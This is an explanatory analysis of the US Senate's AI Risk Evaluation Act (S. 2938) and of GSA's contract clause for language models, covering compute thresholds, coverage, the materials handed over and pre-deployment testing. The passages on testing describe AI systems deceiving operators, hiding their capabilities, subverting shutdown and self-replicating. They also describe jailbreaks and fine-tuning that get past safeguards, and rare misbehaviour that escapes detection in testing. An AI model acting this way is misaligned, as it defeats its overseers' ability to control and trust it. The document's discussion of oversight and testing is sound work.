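# The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 and mandatory federal testing of advanced AI

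## The bill and the two ways to require testing

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) is a bill in the United States Senate. It would require companies that build the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems to take part in a federal testing program and forbid them to release a system unless they had done so. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced it on 29 September 2025. As of 6 December 2026, it was still in committee.

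The government can require companies to submit their models to government testers through a law of this kind or through federal purchasing, where an agency can decline to buy any model whose maker has not submitted it. The two methods apply to different companies and give the government different remedies when a company refuses.

### Advanced models and why governments test them

An AI model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text, images and code and adjust billions of numbers inside the model, known as weights, until it performs well. The most capable models, called "frontier" or "advanced" models, can write software, answer hard questions in chemistry or biology, and work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers don't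 program these abilities individually, so they find out what a new model can do largely by trying it.

Pre-deployment testing takes place before outsiders have access to a model and focuses on what could go badly wrong. Some tests examine capability, such as whether the model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. Others examine behavior, such as whether the model deceives the people who run it or works around attempts to shut it down. Testers often act as attackers, a practice known as red-teaming, and try to "jailbreak" the model, which means getting around the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests.

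Two federal agencies are the main candidates to run the testing. The Department of Energy (DOE) runs the national laboratories and, through its National Nuclear Security Administration, the nuclear weapons program. S. 2938 would place its testing program in DOE. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's AI testing center, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It already evaluates models under voluntary agreements with their developers. By November 2026, its official name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

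CAISI's practice gives some idea of what such testing involves. NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that the center has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often give the center versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model could do if someone else removed them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part.

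One reason to test a model before release is that release can be irreversible. A developer that publishes a model's weights for download cannot get them back if a later test finds a problem. Even a model that stays on the company's own servers can do damage before anyone notices a problem. Another reason is that government specialists have classified knowledge about weapons and foreign hacking that a company's testers mostly lack, while the company knows things about its model that officials would like to learn before an adversary does.

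*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) compared AI testing with car safety testing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. The parallel is loose because federal testing of AI models began under President Biden with companies' voluntary promises to share details of their systems.

### A statute and a contract condition

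A statutory mandate is a duty that an act of Congress places on everyone the act covers, whether or not they deal with the government. If Congress required testing of every model above a certain size, a company with such a model would have to submit it for testing even if it sold the model only to the public, as a chatbot subscription.

Suppose instead that there is no law, but the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, signs contracts only for models that CAISI has tested. A company that wants federal agencies as customers will submit its model. The chatbot company can ignore the requirement. Such a condition works only to the extent that companies want federal business, because they can avoid it by not selling to the government.

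The GSA example is hypothetical, but it is close to existing practice. NIST has announced a partnership in which CAISI helps GSA evaluate the AI systems that agencies use, and the planned products include guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments." Deployment there appears to mean that an agency starts using a tool internally, while in S. 2938 it means the developer's release of a system to outsiders. An assessment for a federal buyer could therefore come long after the public has had the model.

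CAISI's existing agreements with developers belong to neither route. A company enters them by choice, and the agreements do not turn on a sale.

### What S. 2938 provides

The bill opens with findings in a "sense of Congress", a declaration without legal force. Congress would state that AI is advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains" and that the country needs a secure testing program to produce "data-driven options" for managing the risks. The program's stated purpose is to give Congress evidence for later regulation, which helps explain why the rest of the bill makes information collection compulsory but is quite tentative about what should happen next.

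The bill's definitions largely determine its scope. An "advanced artificial intelligence system" is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A covered developer is a person who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. To "deploy" a system is to release, sell or otherwise give access to it outside the developer's custody, including through open-source release.

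The tests themselves are to estimate the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident". The bill's definition of that phrase covers:

- a loss-of-control scenario;
- a risk that a foreign adversary, terrorist organization or other adversary of the United States will turn the system into a weapon;
- a threat to critical infrastructure;
- a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets;
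- scheming behavior, meaning that a system deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding what it can do;
- an attempt at any of these.

The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario very broadly. The definition covers a system that subverts its own shutdown, but also one that merely "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which would seem to include an ordinary software fault. This breadth matters less than it might, because the definition sets what DOE's testers should look for and doesn't trigger any penalty or duty to report incidents. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can act on its own for long periods, match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The breadth of that definition also matters less than it might, because the term appears only in the program's research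 tasks and its reports to Congress.

The bill requires each covered developer to participate in the program and to give the Secretary of Energy, on request, the materials needed to run it, which may include the system's code, training data and weights. No one may deploy an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce without meeting these requirements. Violating either rule carries a fine of at least $1 million a day.

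These provisions impose a participation requirement, which a developer satisfies by submitting to the tests and supplying the materials, whatever the tests find. An approval requirement, or licensing, would allow a model's release only after an authority accepted it or it met a set standard. Press coverage blurred the two. Nextgov, in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, reported that a model could not reach consumers until it met "the bill's required safety criteria", but the bill contains no such criteria. Chemical Facility Security News read the bill more closely in *Review* (2025), a blog post on the version as introduced. It noted that DOE would gain no power to regulate developers, but argued that compulsory disclosure backed by a penalty would still create "a de facto regulatory scheme", one certain to grow into active regulation. The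 prediction of growth is a guess, though the bill's reporting duties lend it some support.

DOE would have 90 days from enactment to set up the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would offer standardized and classified testing, including red-teaming at least as tough as the jailbreaking that testers expect in the real world. Where feasible, it would arrange independent third-party assessments and blind evaluations. Each participant would get a formal report on the risks that testers identified, and DOE would develop recommendations for containing them. DOE would also develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization", if superintelligence seems likely to arise.

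The duty to participate in the testing program has no start date of its own, so it would presumably apply from enactment, up to three months before the program existed. The bill does not explain how a developer planning a release in those months could comply.

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. If DOE took its full 90 days to set up the program, the first plan would be based on about nine months of testing. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing continuously. It must also suggest any changes to federal oversight or resources that a permanent system may need, such as a new agency. DOE would update the plan at least once a year. The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed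 it.

S. 2938 does not authorize any money for the program it creates. Many such bills state how much Congress may later appropriate, but this one does not, so DOE would have to pay for the testing out of its existing budget or wait for Congress to fund it separately. The bill mentions "additional funding" only as something the Secretary might recommend in the plan.

### Where the bill came from

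Hawley and Blumenthal presented the bill as a response to companies that were moving too fast and disclosing too little. In a release from his office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Hawley argued that AI's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported" and that national security, civil liberties and labor protections should not come second to the technology. Blumenthal accused AI companies of rushing unsafe products to market, often without basic testing, and wanted "a federal entity" to examine their models. In a description shared with Axios for *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025), the sponsors contrasted the bill with proposals that "take a hands-off approach to AI".

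That contrast was clearly aimed at the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration had published two months earlier. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, the plan put innovation and removing barriers ahead of guardrails.

The two senators' first joint plan for AI legislation went considerably further. In September 2023, Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. That month, *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), from Blumenthal's office, announced their bipartisan framework, a set of principles for a future law without bill text. The framework proposed that companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, should register with an independent oversight body and obtain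 a license. To hold a license, a company would have to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share in enforcement.

Licensing was one of the framework's five parts. The others would have let people sue AI companies for harms, used export controls to keep advanced models and hardware from China and Russia, required disclosures about training data and accuracy, and protected consumers by giving them a right to human review of adverse decisions and strictly limiting generative AI involving children. At a hearing the following week, Senator Blumenthal compared the need for AI rules to the need for specific rules on medical devices and cars (*Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). He hoped for legislation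 by the end of that year, but Congress did not enact the framework.

Like the framework, S. 2938 calls for testing before release, but it drops nearly everything else, including the license, the independent body, the right to sue and the consumer protections. The framework would have required developers to maintain their own testing programs as a condition of the license, whereas the bill has DOE run a program that developers must join. The bill also includes damage to labor markets among the incidents that DOE must study; Blumenthal conceded in 2023 that the framework did not deal directly with mass unemployment. Instead of requiring licenses now, the bill would gather evidence first and have the Secretary make recommendations to Congress on licensing, among other subjects.

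### How it would become law

S. 2938 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which can hold hearings, amend the bill and send it to the full Senate, or take no action. Most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes on the Senate floor (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill's sponsors pressed for a vote in a September 2026 letter (Solender, 2026). By then, Senator Marsha Blackburn had become the bill's third backer (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*).

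The House of Representatives must then agree to identical text. After that, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. According to the Congressional Research Service's introduction to the process, overrides are so rare that Congress typically has to accommodate the president's position earlier.

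All of these steps have to happen within one two-year Congress. The 119th Congress, in which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, ends in early January 2027 (Adair, Bedell and colleagues, *Congress' Remaining 2026 To-Do List*, 2026). At the start of 2026, the law firm Arnold & Porter listed 17 December as the last scheduled day of session in the House, which leaves even less time. If the bill is not law when the 119th Congress ends, it lapses. A senator could reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it would have a new number and start over in committee.

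## Which developers and models each route reaches

If Congress passed S. 2938, few companies would have to do anything at first. Coverage depends on how much computation went into training a system and on what the company then does with it, regardless of the company's revenue, nationality or line of business. A contract condition instead applies when a federal agency buys a model, which may well be far too small for the bill to cover.

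### Who counts as a developer under the bill

The compute threshold in the U.S. Senate text is 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Those are the two main ways computers represent numbers, and because the bill counts both, a developer can't stay below the threshold by switching to a less demanding number format.

The threshold applies to a "system", which the bill defines as "a particular model, program, or tool". For most purposes the system is the model. Some products, however, pass each question to whichever of several models suits it best, and the bill has no rule for them. If the whole product counts as the "program", its training compute might be the sum of its models' training compute, so several models below the threshold could together make up a system above it.

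The definition of a covered developer includes anyone who owns an advanced system, so a company that bought a finished model, or bought the laboratory that made it, would have a duty to participate even if it had never trained a model itself. The definition also includes anyone who takes "steps to initiate a training run", so the duty can begin before there is a model to test. That wording fits badly with the definition of an advanced system as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, because a system hasn't been trained yet when a run starts. The sensible reading is that coverage begins when a developer starts a run that it expects to exceed that threshold. A developer could still argue that the duty begins only when the count passes 10^26, perhaps months later.

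Offering a chatbot by subscription, giving business customers access through an API and releasing a model's weights for public download all count as deployment. Read literally, the definition also covers giving outside safety testers access to an unreleased model. But the ban on deployment covers only systems deployed "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", so it probably doesn't apply to access given purely for testing, though it probably does apply to an early trial with selected customers.

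S. 2938 takes its definition of "interstate or foreign commerce" from federal firearms law, section 921(a) of title 18. The definition covers commerce between a place in one state and any place outside that state, but not commerce between two places in the same state, even if the goods pass through another state on the way. In principle, a Californian developer with only Californian customers might escape the bill. But hardly any developer that can afford 10^26 operations would sell in only one state, and a public website is available in other states from the day it launches.

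These definitions do not exempt models trained before the bill became law. The owner of an older model above the threshold would have to take part in the program, and continuing to sell access to that model would presumably count as deploying it.

### Counting to 10^26

The bill doesn't prescribe a method of counting. The usual estimate for a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

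Parameters are mostly the model's weights. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations, 4 percent below the bill's threshold. With 500 billion parameters and the same amount of text, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the bill applies. Training the smaller model on two trillion more tokens would also put it over the threshold.

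A model's advertised size can overstate the computation needed to train it, because a "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those enter the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token would need 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on the same 40 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the threshold.

Another way to count operations is from the hardware. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent of that speed. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^26 in about 145 days. With 100,000 chips, it would take 29 days. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models and the computing used to train them, uses both methods where developers publish enough detail.

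The formula covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Most developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. This is clearly training, so the bill seems to count it, but an estimate based on the pretraining text leaves it out. Each token of an attempt takes roughly two operations per parameter to generate and six to learn from. The 400-billion-parameter model is 4 × 10^24 operations short of the threshold, so it would cross after about 1.25 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning. It's unclear whether generating the attempts counts as training, and if it doesn't, the model would need about 1.7 trillion tokens.

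Distillation creates a larger gap. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model can pick up much of the large one's ability. Training a 50-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens of those outputs takes 3 × 10^24 operations, 3 percent of the threshold, even if training the large model took well over 10^26. The bill has no provision that adds the large model's training operations to the small model's total.

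The threshold also excludes computation used to run a model after training. Many models reason at length before they answer, and longer reasoning often produces a better answer, so a developer can improve performance without further training. S. 2938 defines "computing power" to include resources used to "deploy, and run" models, but this probably doesn't change what counts toward the threshold, which covers only the computing power with which a system "was trained".

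### Which models are over the line

Many developers don't publish how much compute they use in training, so outsiders have to estimate how many models the bill would cover. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026. Epoch AI has also compiled a list of 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold. Where a developer had released no details, Epoch AI inferred the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. Such estimates are good enough for research but a poor basis for a fine, so DOE would need the developer's own records to settle a close case.

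The companies with the most capable models are the most likely to have covered ones. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by ability. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model. The index does not measure training compute, so these rankings are only circumstantial evidence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models above the compute threshold.

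The location of AI hardware also makes it likely that S. 2938 would mainly cover American companies in its first years. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* for November that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Foreign companies can rent American chips, though, so a country's share of computing capacity may differ from its share of developers.

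### Why the threshold ages

A threshold set at a fixed number of operations becomes a worse guide to danger over time, partly because it covers more and more models. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the number of models above 10^26 operations would rise from 10 in 2026 to more than 200 by 2030, and Bogaart and colleagues found that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. A testing program that began with a handful of frontier models could end up covering hundreds, many of them ordinary by then.

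Dangerous models can also fall below the threshold as algorithms improve, because developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability. Suppose, for illustration, that the requirement halves every year. A capability that took 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 10^26 in 2026 and 2.5 × 10^25 in 2028. A developer could then release a model with that capability without any federal testing, though it would be no safer than the model DOE would have tested in 2025.

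Recent findings suggest how quickly capabilities spread, although none measures training efficiency directly. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matched the cybersecurity scores that the top closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Bogaart and colleagues described a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. The bill would cover GLM 5.3 only if its training took more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its hacking ability. Stewart (2026) reported in the early October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Prices also depend on chips and competition,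 so they are weaker evidence about algorithms.

Hawley and Blumenthal evidently anticipated the problem. The plan that the Secretary of Energy must send to Congress has to propose governance strategies that account for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency". However, the plan would only make recommendations and would not itself change the threshold.

To change the definition of an advanced system, the Secretary would have to write a rule containing a new one. The new definition need not count operations and could, for example, use results on tests of dangerous capabilities. The Secretary would then send the rule to Congress, and it would take effect only once a joint resolution approving it became law. The Constitution allows Congress to require this form of approval. Like a bill, a joint resolution has to pass both chambers and go to the president. S. 2938 sets no deadline for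 a vote and provides no fast-track procedure.

Congress could amend the number at any time without waiting for DOE, so the procedure mainly gives Congress an expert draft to vote on. If Congress does nothing, the threshold stays at 10^26 operations. DOE could not apply the Act to an alarming model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, or exempt a harmless one, such as a very large weather model, that took 2 × 10^26.

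### The GSA's AI clause

The closest existing thing to a contract condition is GSAR 552.239-7001, a clause in GSA's acquisition regulation (the GSAR). The clause, titled *Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems*, deals with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Its main purpose is to protect government data.

GSA issued a draft in March 2026 and a revised draft on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The final version appeared at the end of September as a "class deviation", which lets GSA depart from its published regulation across a class of contracts while formal rulemaking continues. Contracting officers, who sign and manage federal contracts, could use it immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October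 (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*). For existing contracts, the contracting officer decides whether to apply it (Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

*GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) applies GSA's class deviations to all of the agency's contracting activities and procurements. The deviations also affect other agencies, because they buy through contracts that GSA has negotiated. The law firm Alston & Bird described the June draft as meant for these government-wide contracts, including the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalog of suppliers with terms already agreed. But an agency that buys a model under its own contract rather than through GSA doesn't have to use the clause.

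According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final clause applies when the government buys an LLM, a chatbot, an agentic system, a document tool with an LLM inside or something similar. The LLM has to be a material feature of the product, and government data has to go into it or come out of it. The clause has no compute threshold, so it applies to a small model that summarizes letters for an agency just as it would to the largest model on the market.

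The clause is "self-deleting", meaning that it drops out of a contract automatically when it doesn't apply. It doesn't apply if the contractor uses an LLM only in its own internal systems, or if the product includes LLM features that the government doesn't require, use or allow to process its data. A construction company that drafts its emails with a chatbot is therefore exempt, even if GSA is its biggest customer.

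Contractors often build their products on another company's model, so it matters which suppliers the clause binds. The main contractor has to pass the clause's terms down to any subcontractor that designs, develops, deploys, operates or monitors an LLM that processes government data. The final text narrows "subcontractor" to firms that handle the data themselves. An AI company is therefore a subcontractor if it runs its model on its own servers and answers an agency's queries through a contractor's product, but not if the contractor downloads the weights and runs them on separate machines, as long as the company never sees the data. Nvidia had argued for something like this in its comments on the June draft: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (quoted by Will).

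During the drafting, Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected that the June version might exclude open-source AI (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). PSC (2026), a contractors' association, said the obligations that would pass down to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. One difficulty is that a developer who publishes weights for anyone to download may have no contract with the companies that use them, and so no occasion to agree to those obligations.

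The final clause distinguishes three kinds of openness. A "fully open model" has public architecture, weights, code and training data. An "open-weight model" has public weights but private training code and data. An "open-LLM component" is open-source software that forms part of an LLM product. Contractors don't have to pass the clause's rules on foreign origin and control down to suppliers of fully open models or open-LLM components. This exception doesn't cover open-weight models, apparently because a buyer can't inspect how the developer made them.

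### Whether the clause requires safety testing

The clause gives the government the right to run its own automated checks on a model, according to Will. These can cover safety, accuracy, bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else officials choose. No agency has to use that right, and the clause sets no minimum score. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the government may run its own benchmarks on the system as the contractor has configured it for federal users, and that the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the tools. By then, the public may have been using the same model for months.

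Several other terms help an agency notice changes in a product it already has. A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both versions at once, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor. When an outside supplier controls the model, the contractor only has to pass on the supplier's notice within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor.

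The clause comes closest to compulsory testing on political bias. A 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow its "unbiased AI principles". Will reported that contractors must therefore give the government documentation and testing methods related to those principles if it asks. These requirements don't involve CAISI or cover the dangers that S. 2938 addresses, such as help with weapons or a system that evades its operators.

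As of early December 2026, no federal contract rule appears to require CAISI testing for eligibility, and no agency seems to have published a concrete proposal for one. The obvious place for such a rule would be the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common purchasing rules for most executive agencies, because it would then also apply to agencies that don't buy through GSA. In October, industry and legal experts asked the council that writes the FAR to set standards for AI in procurement, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). But the gap the report identified was the lack of any rule on how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids.

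### Five cases

The testing condition is still hypothetical, so the GSA clause is mainly a guide to how far such a condition might reach. Suppose GSA added a sentence requiring CAISI to test any model before an agency could buy it.

**A US laboratory with federal contracts** trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and sells it to consumers, businesses and agencies. Under S. 2938, it must take part in DOE's program before it releases the model to anyone. The GSA clause applies only to the federal sale, as would the imagined testing sentence. The laboratory could therefore release the new model to the public, keep selling agencies last year's version and send CAISI nothing new. GSA could close that gap by requiring vendors to submit every frontier model they release in order to sell any of them to agencies. For this laboratory, that condition would cover nearly as much as the bill does,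 for as long as the laboratory wanted federal business.

**A US laboratory without federal contracts.** S. 2938 applies to this laboratory just as it does to a federal contractor, because the bill's coverage doesn't depend on who the customers are. The contract route reaches the laboratory only indirectly. If a software company builds the model into a product for a federal agency, and the agency's data passes through the laboratory's servers, the laboratory becomes a subcontractor and the clause's terms apply to it. If the laboratory refuses those terms, the software company has to find another model. A laboratory that earns its money from consumers might lose little revenue by refusing.

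S. 2938 covers a foreign developer that releases open weights if its model took more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill's definition of a covered developer has no nationality limit, and publishing the weights counts as deployment. But the bill would be hard to enforce against a company with no American offices or assets.

The more awkward gap concerns Americans who use the model. Suppose a US cloud company downloads the weights and sells access to the unmodified model. Under the bill's definition, only a covered developer can "deploy" a system. The cloud company has not designed, produced or modified anything, so it counts as a covered developer only if it "owns" the system. Either reading of "owns" leads to a result the sponsors seem not to have wanted. If holding a licensed copy is ownership, every business that runs the model on its own machines becomes a covered developer. If it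 isn't, the cloud company can lawfully sell access to a powerful foreign model that DOE has never seen.

Under the GSA clause, a foreign developer that only publishes a model's weights and never handles government data has no obligations. The contractor that offers the model to an agency must comply with the clause, including its rules on foreign control. If the clause included the imagined testing sentence, the contractor would also have to arrange for CAISI to test the model, which is fairly easy when anyone can download it. A contract condition may therefore secure tests of foreign open-weight models more readily than the statute would, but only for models that someone wants to sell to the government.

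**A startup that fine-tunes a covered open model** trains the finished model further to adapt it to a particular job. For example, it might take an open model with 500 billion parameters, already over the threshold of 10^26 operations, and train it on a billion tokens of medical records. By the usual formula, that takes 3 × 10^21 operations, one forty-thousandth of what the original developer used. The resulting system still "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations if the original training counts, as it presumably does. The startup is then a covered developer if it "substantially modifies" the model, a phrase S. 2938 doesn't define.

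The number of operations would be a poor test of which fine-tuned versions count, because a short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, adding substantial risk with little computation. But if every fine-tuned version counts, thousands of small companies might have to participate in DOE's program, and DOE could ask them for training data that only the original developer has. The bill has no exemption for small companies, and its minimum fine of $1 million a day would apply to startups as well as to OpenAI.

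The GSA clause is much simpler for the startup. It applies if the startup sells its medical model to a federal hospital through a GSA contract, but not if it sells only to private hospitals. Whether the base model meets the bill's threshold makes no difference.

If a laboratory trains a model above the bill's threshold but uses it only to write the company's own code and run its research, it has not deployed the model, so the ban on deployment doesn't apply. But S. 2938 separately requires developers to participate in the testing program, and that requirement applies even before a release. If the laboratory trained the model with a later release in mind, it was probably a covered developer from the start of the training run. If it never means to release the model, the outcome depends on whether writing code for products that the company sells across the country is "use in interstate or foreign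 commerce". A court could plausibly decide either way.

The contract route doesn't reach a model that a developer keeps for internal use. The government isn't buying that model, and the GSA clause doesn't apply when a contractor uses an LLM only in its own systems. Even a condition that covered every model a vendor released would exclude it. To reach it, GSA would have to require vendors to submit models they had trained but not released.

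## What developers hand over and what the tests decide

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens, enough to put it over the compute threshold. Before selling it to the public as a chatbot, the laboratory has to take part in DOE's program, which starts with handing over materials.

### What DOE may request

The laboratory must give the Secretary of Energy, on request, whatever is "necessary to carry out the program". Under the U.S. Senate text, this may include:

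- the system's underlying code;
- the data used in training;
- the weights;
- the "interface engine or other implementation", probably a slip for "inference engine", the usual name for the software that runs a finished model;
- detailed information about the training, the architecture "or other aspects" of the system.

The weights are easy to hand over because, at two bytes per parameter, they fill one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. The training text fills about 160 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token.

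Testers would gain most from the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, testers can only send the model questions and read its output. Grey-box access also shows them some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. White-box access shows them everything, including the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes as it runs), and lets them fine-tune the model. If a model refuses a question about growing a pathogen, a black-box tester may not be able to tell whether it is unable to answer or only trained to refuse. A white-box tester can fine-tune the model to stop refusing and then ask the question again.

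Outside evaluators mostly get only days of black-box access. Apollo Research, a private testing group, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. If DOE requested everything on the bill's list, it would have roughly the deepest access that Charnock and colleagues describe. They suggest that level for models with a large jump in capability or when a release decision depends on the results. But the bill sets no minimum time for testing, and time matters about as much as access.

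DOE also may not know whom to ask, because the bill doesn't require developers to notify it that a training run has begun or that a release is near. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a mostly enthusiastic analysis, criticizes the bill for not requiring disclosure before training or before a company uses a model internally. That is slightly too harsh, because a company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start a training run, and DOE could request information from then on, though it won't if it doesn't know about the run.

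### Who could see the weights

Anyone who copies the weights has the model, but the bill sets no rules for how DOE must store them, who may access them or when DOE must delete its copy. Chemical Facility Security News pointed out that the bill does not limit DOE's sharing of what it receives, whether on its own initiative or under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records.

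Other federal laws partly fill this gap. FOIA exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from required disclosure, and a criminal statute punishes federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authorization. Neither law sets a security standard for protecting data held at DOE from foreign intelligence services. Trade secrets can also be property under the Constitution, which raises a separate problem.

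Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards already common in other industries could manage most of the risk. For example, testers could examine the model's internals through an interface without holding a copy, use accounts that expire, or read documents in a supervised room. The bill doesn't require DOE to work this way, but DOE could choose to, since it decides what to request.

### How the testing works

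The program must "offer standardized and classified testing". Standardized tests let DOE compare models. Classified tests let it use secret knowledge about weapons and keep the questions out of later models' training data. But a developer that disputes a result may be unable to check it unless some of its staff have security clearances.

DOE's red teams must have expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors". British testing suggests they would usually get past a model's safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. But the safeguards had improved. Between model generations, the time the institute's red team needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours.

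The program must also, "to the extent feasible", arrange independent third-party assessments and "blind model evaluations". The bill doesn't define "blind", but the word would ordinarily mean that the assessors don't know whose model they are testing. This would guard against favoritism toward a large company or hostility to a foreign one.

The public may never see the formal report that the laboratory receives at the end of testing. Senator Hawley said in his office's release that the testing would leave "Congress and the American people" better informed, but the bill doesn't require DOE to publish anything.

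### What the tests can find out

DOE has to collect data on the *likelihood* of adverse AI incidents for a given system, which is harder than finding out what the system can do. Roughly:

likelihood of an incident = chance that the situation arises × chance that the model causes harm in it

A laboratory test estimates the second factor. The first depends on who uses the model, how many users there are and what they connect it to. DOE can only guess at these before release.

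**Weaponization** is the danger that testers can measure best. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* lists several standard tests. VCT and LAB-Bench test knowledge relevant to making biological or chemical agents, and CyberGym and CyBench set hacking tasks. Testers can also run an "uplift" study, which compares how well people do a harmful task with the model and with existing tools. Uplift studies give better evidence of real-world danger, but they need human subjects and take a long time, so they rarely fit into the weeks before a release. Government testers have plenty of practice in this area. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 systems, including their cyber, chemistry and biology capabilities. DOE cannot learn from any of this whether an adversary will try to use a particular model.

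To test for threats to **critical infrastructure**, testers use cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. DOE could build one that resembles a power company's control system. The results would show whether the model can attack that kind of network, though a real utility with old equipment and a missed security update might be much easier to attack.

**Loss of control** depends partly on a model's abilities, such as whether it can copy itself across the internet, which RepliBench tests. It also depends on propensity, meaning what the model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave. Propensity is harder to measure because the misbehavior may be rare. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If it misbehaves in one run in a thousand, 122 test runs would show no misbehavior about 89 percent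 of the time. Once released, the same model might do a million comparable tasks a day and misbehave in a thousand of them.

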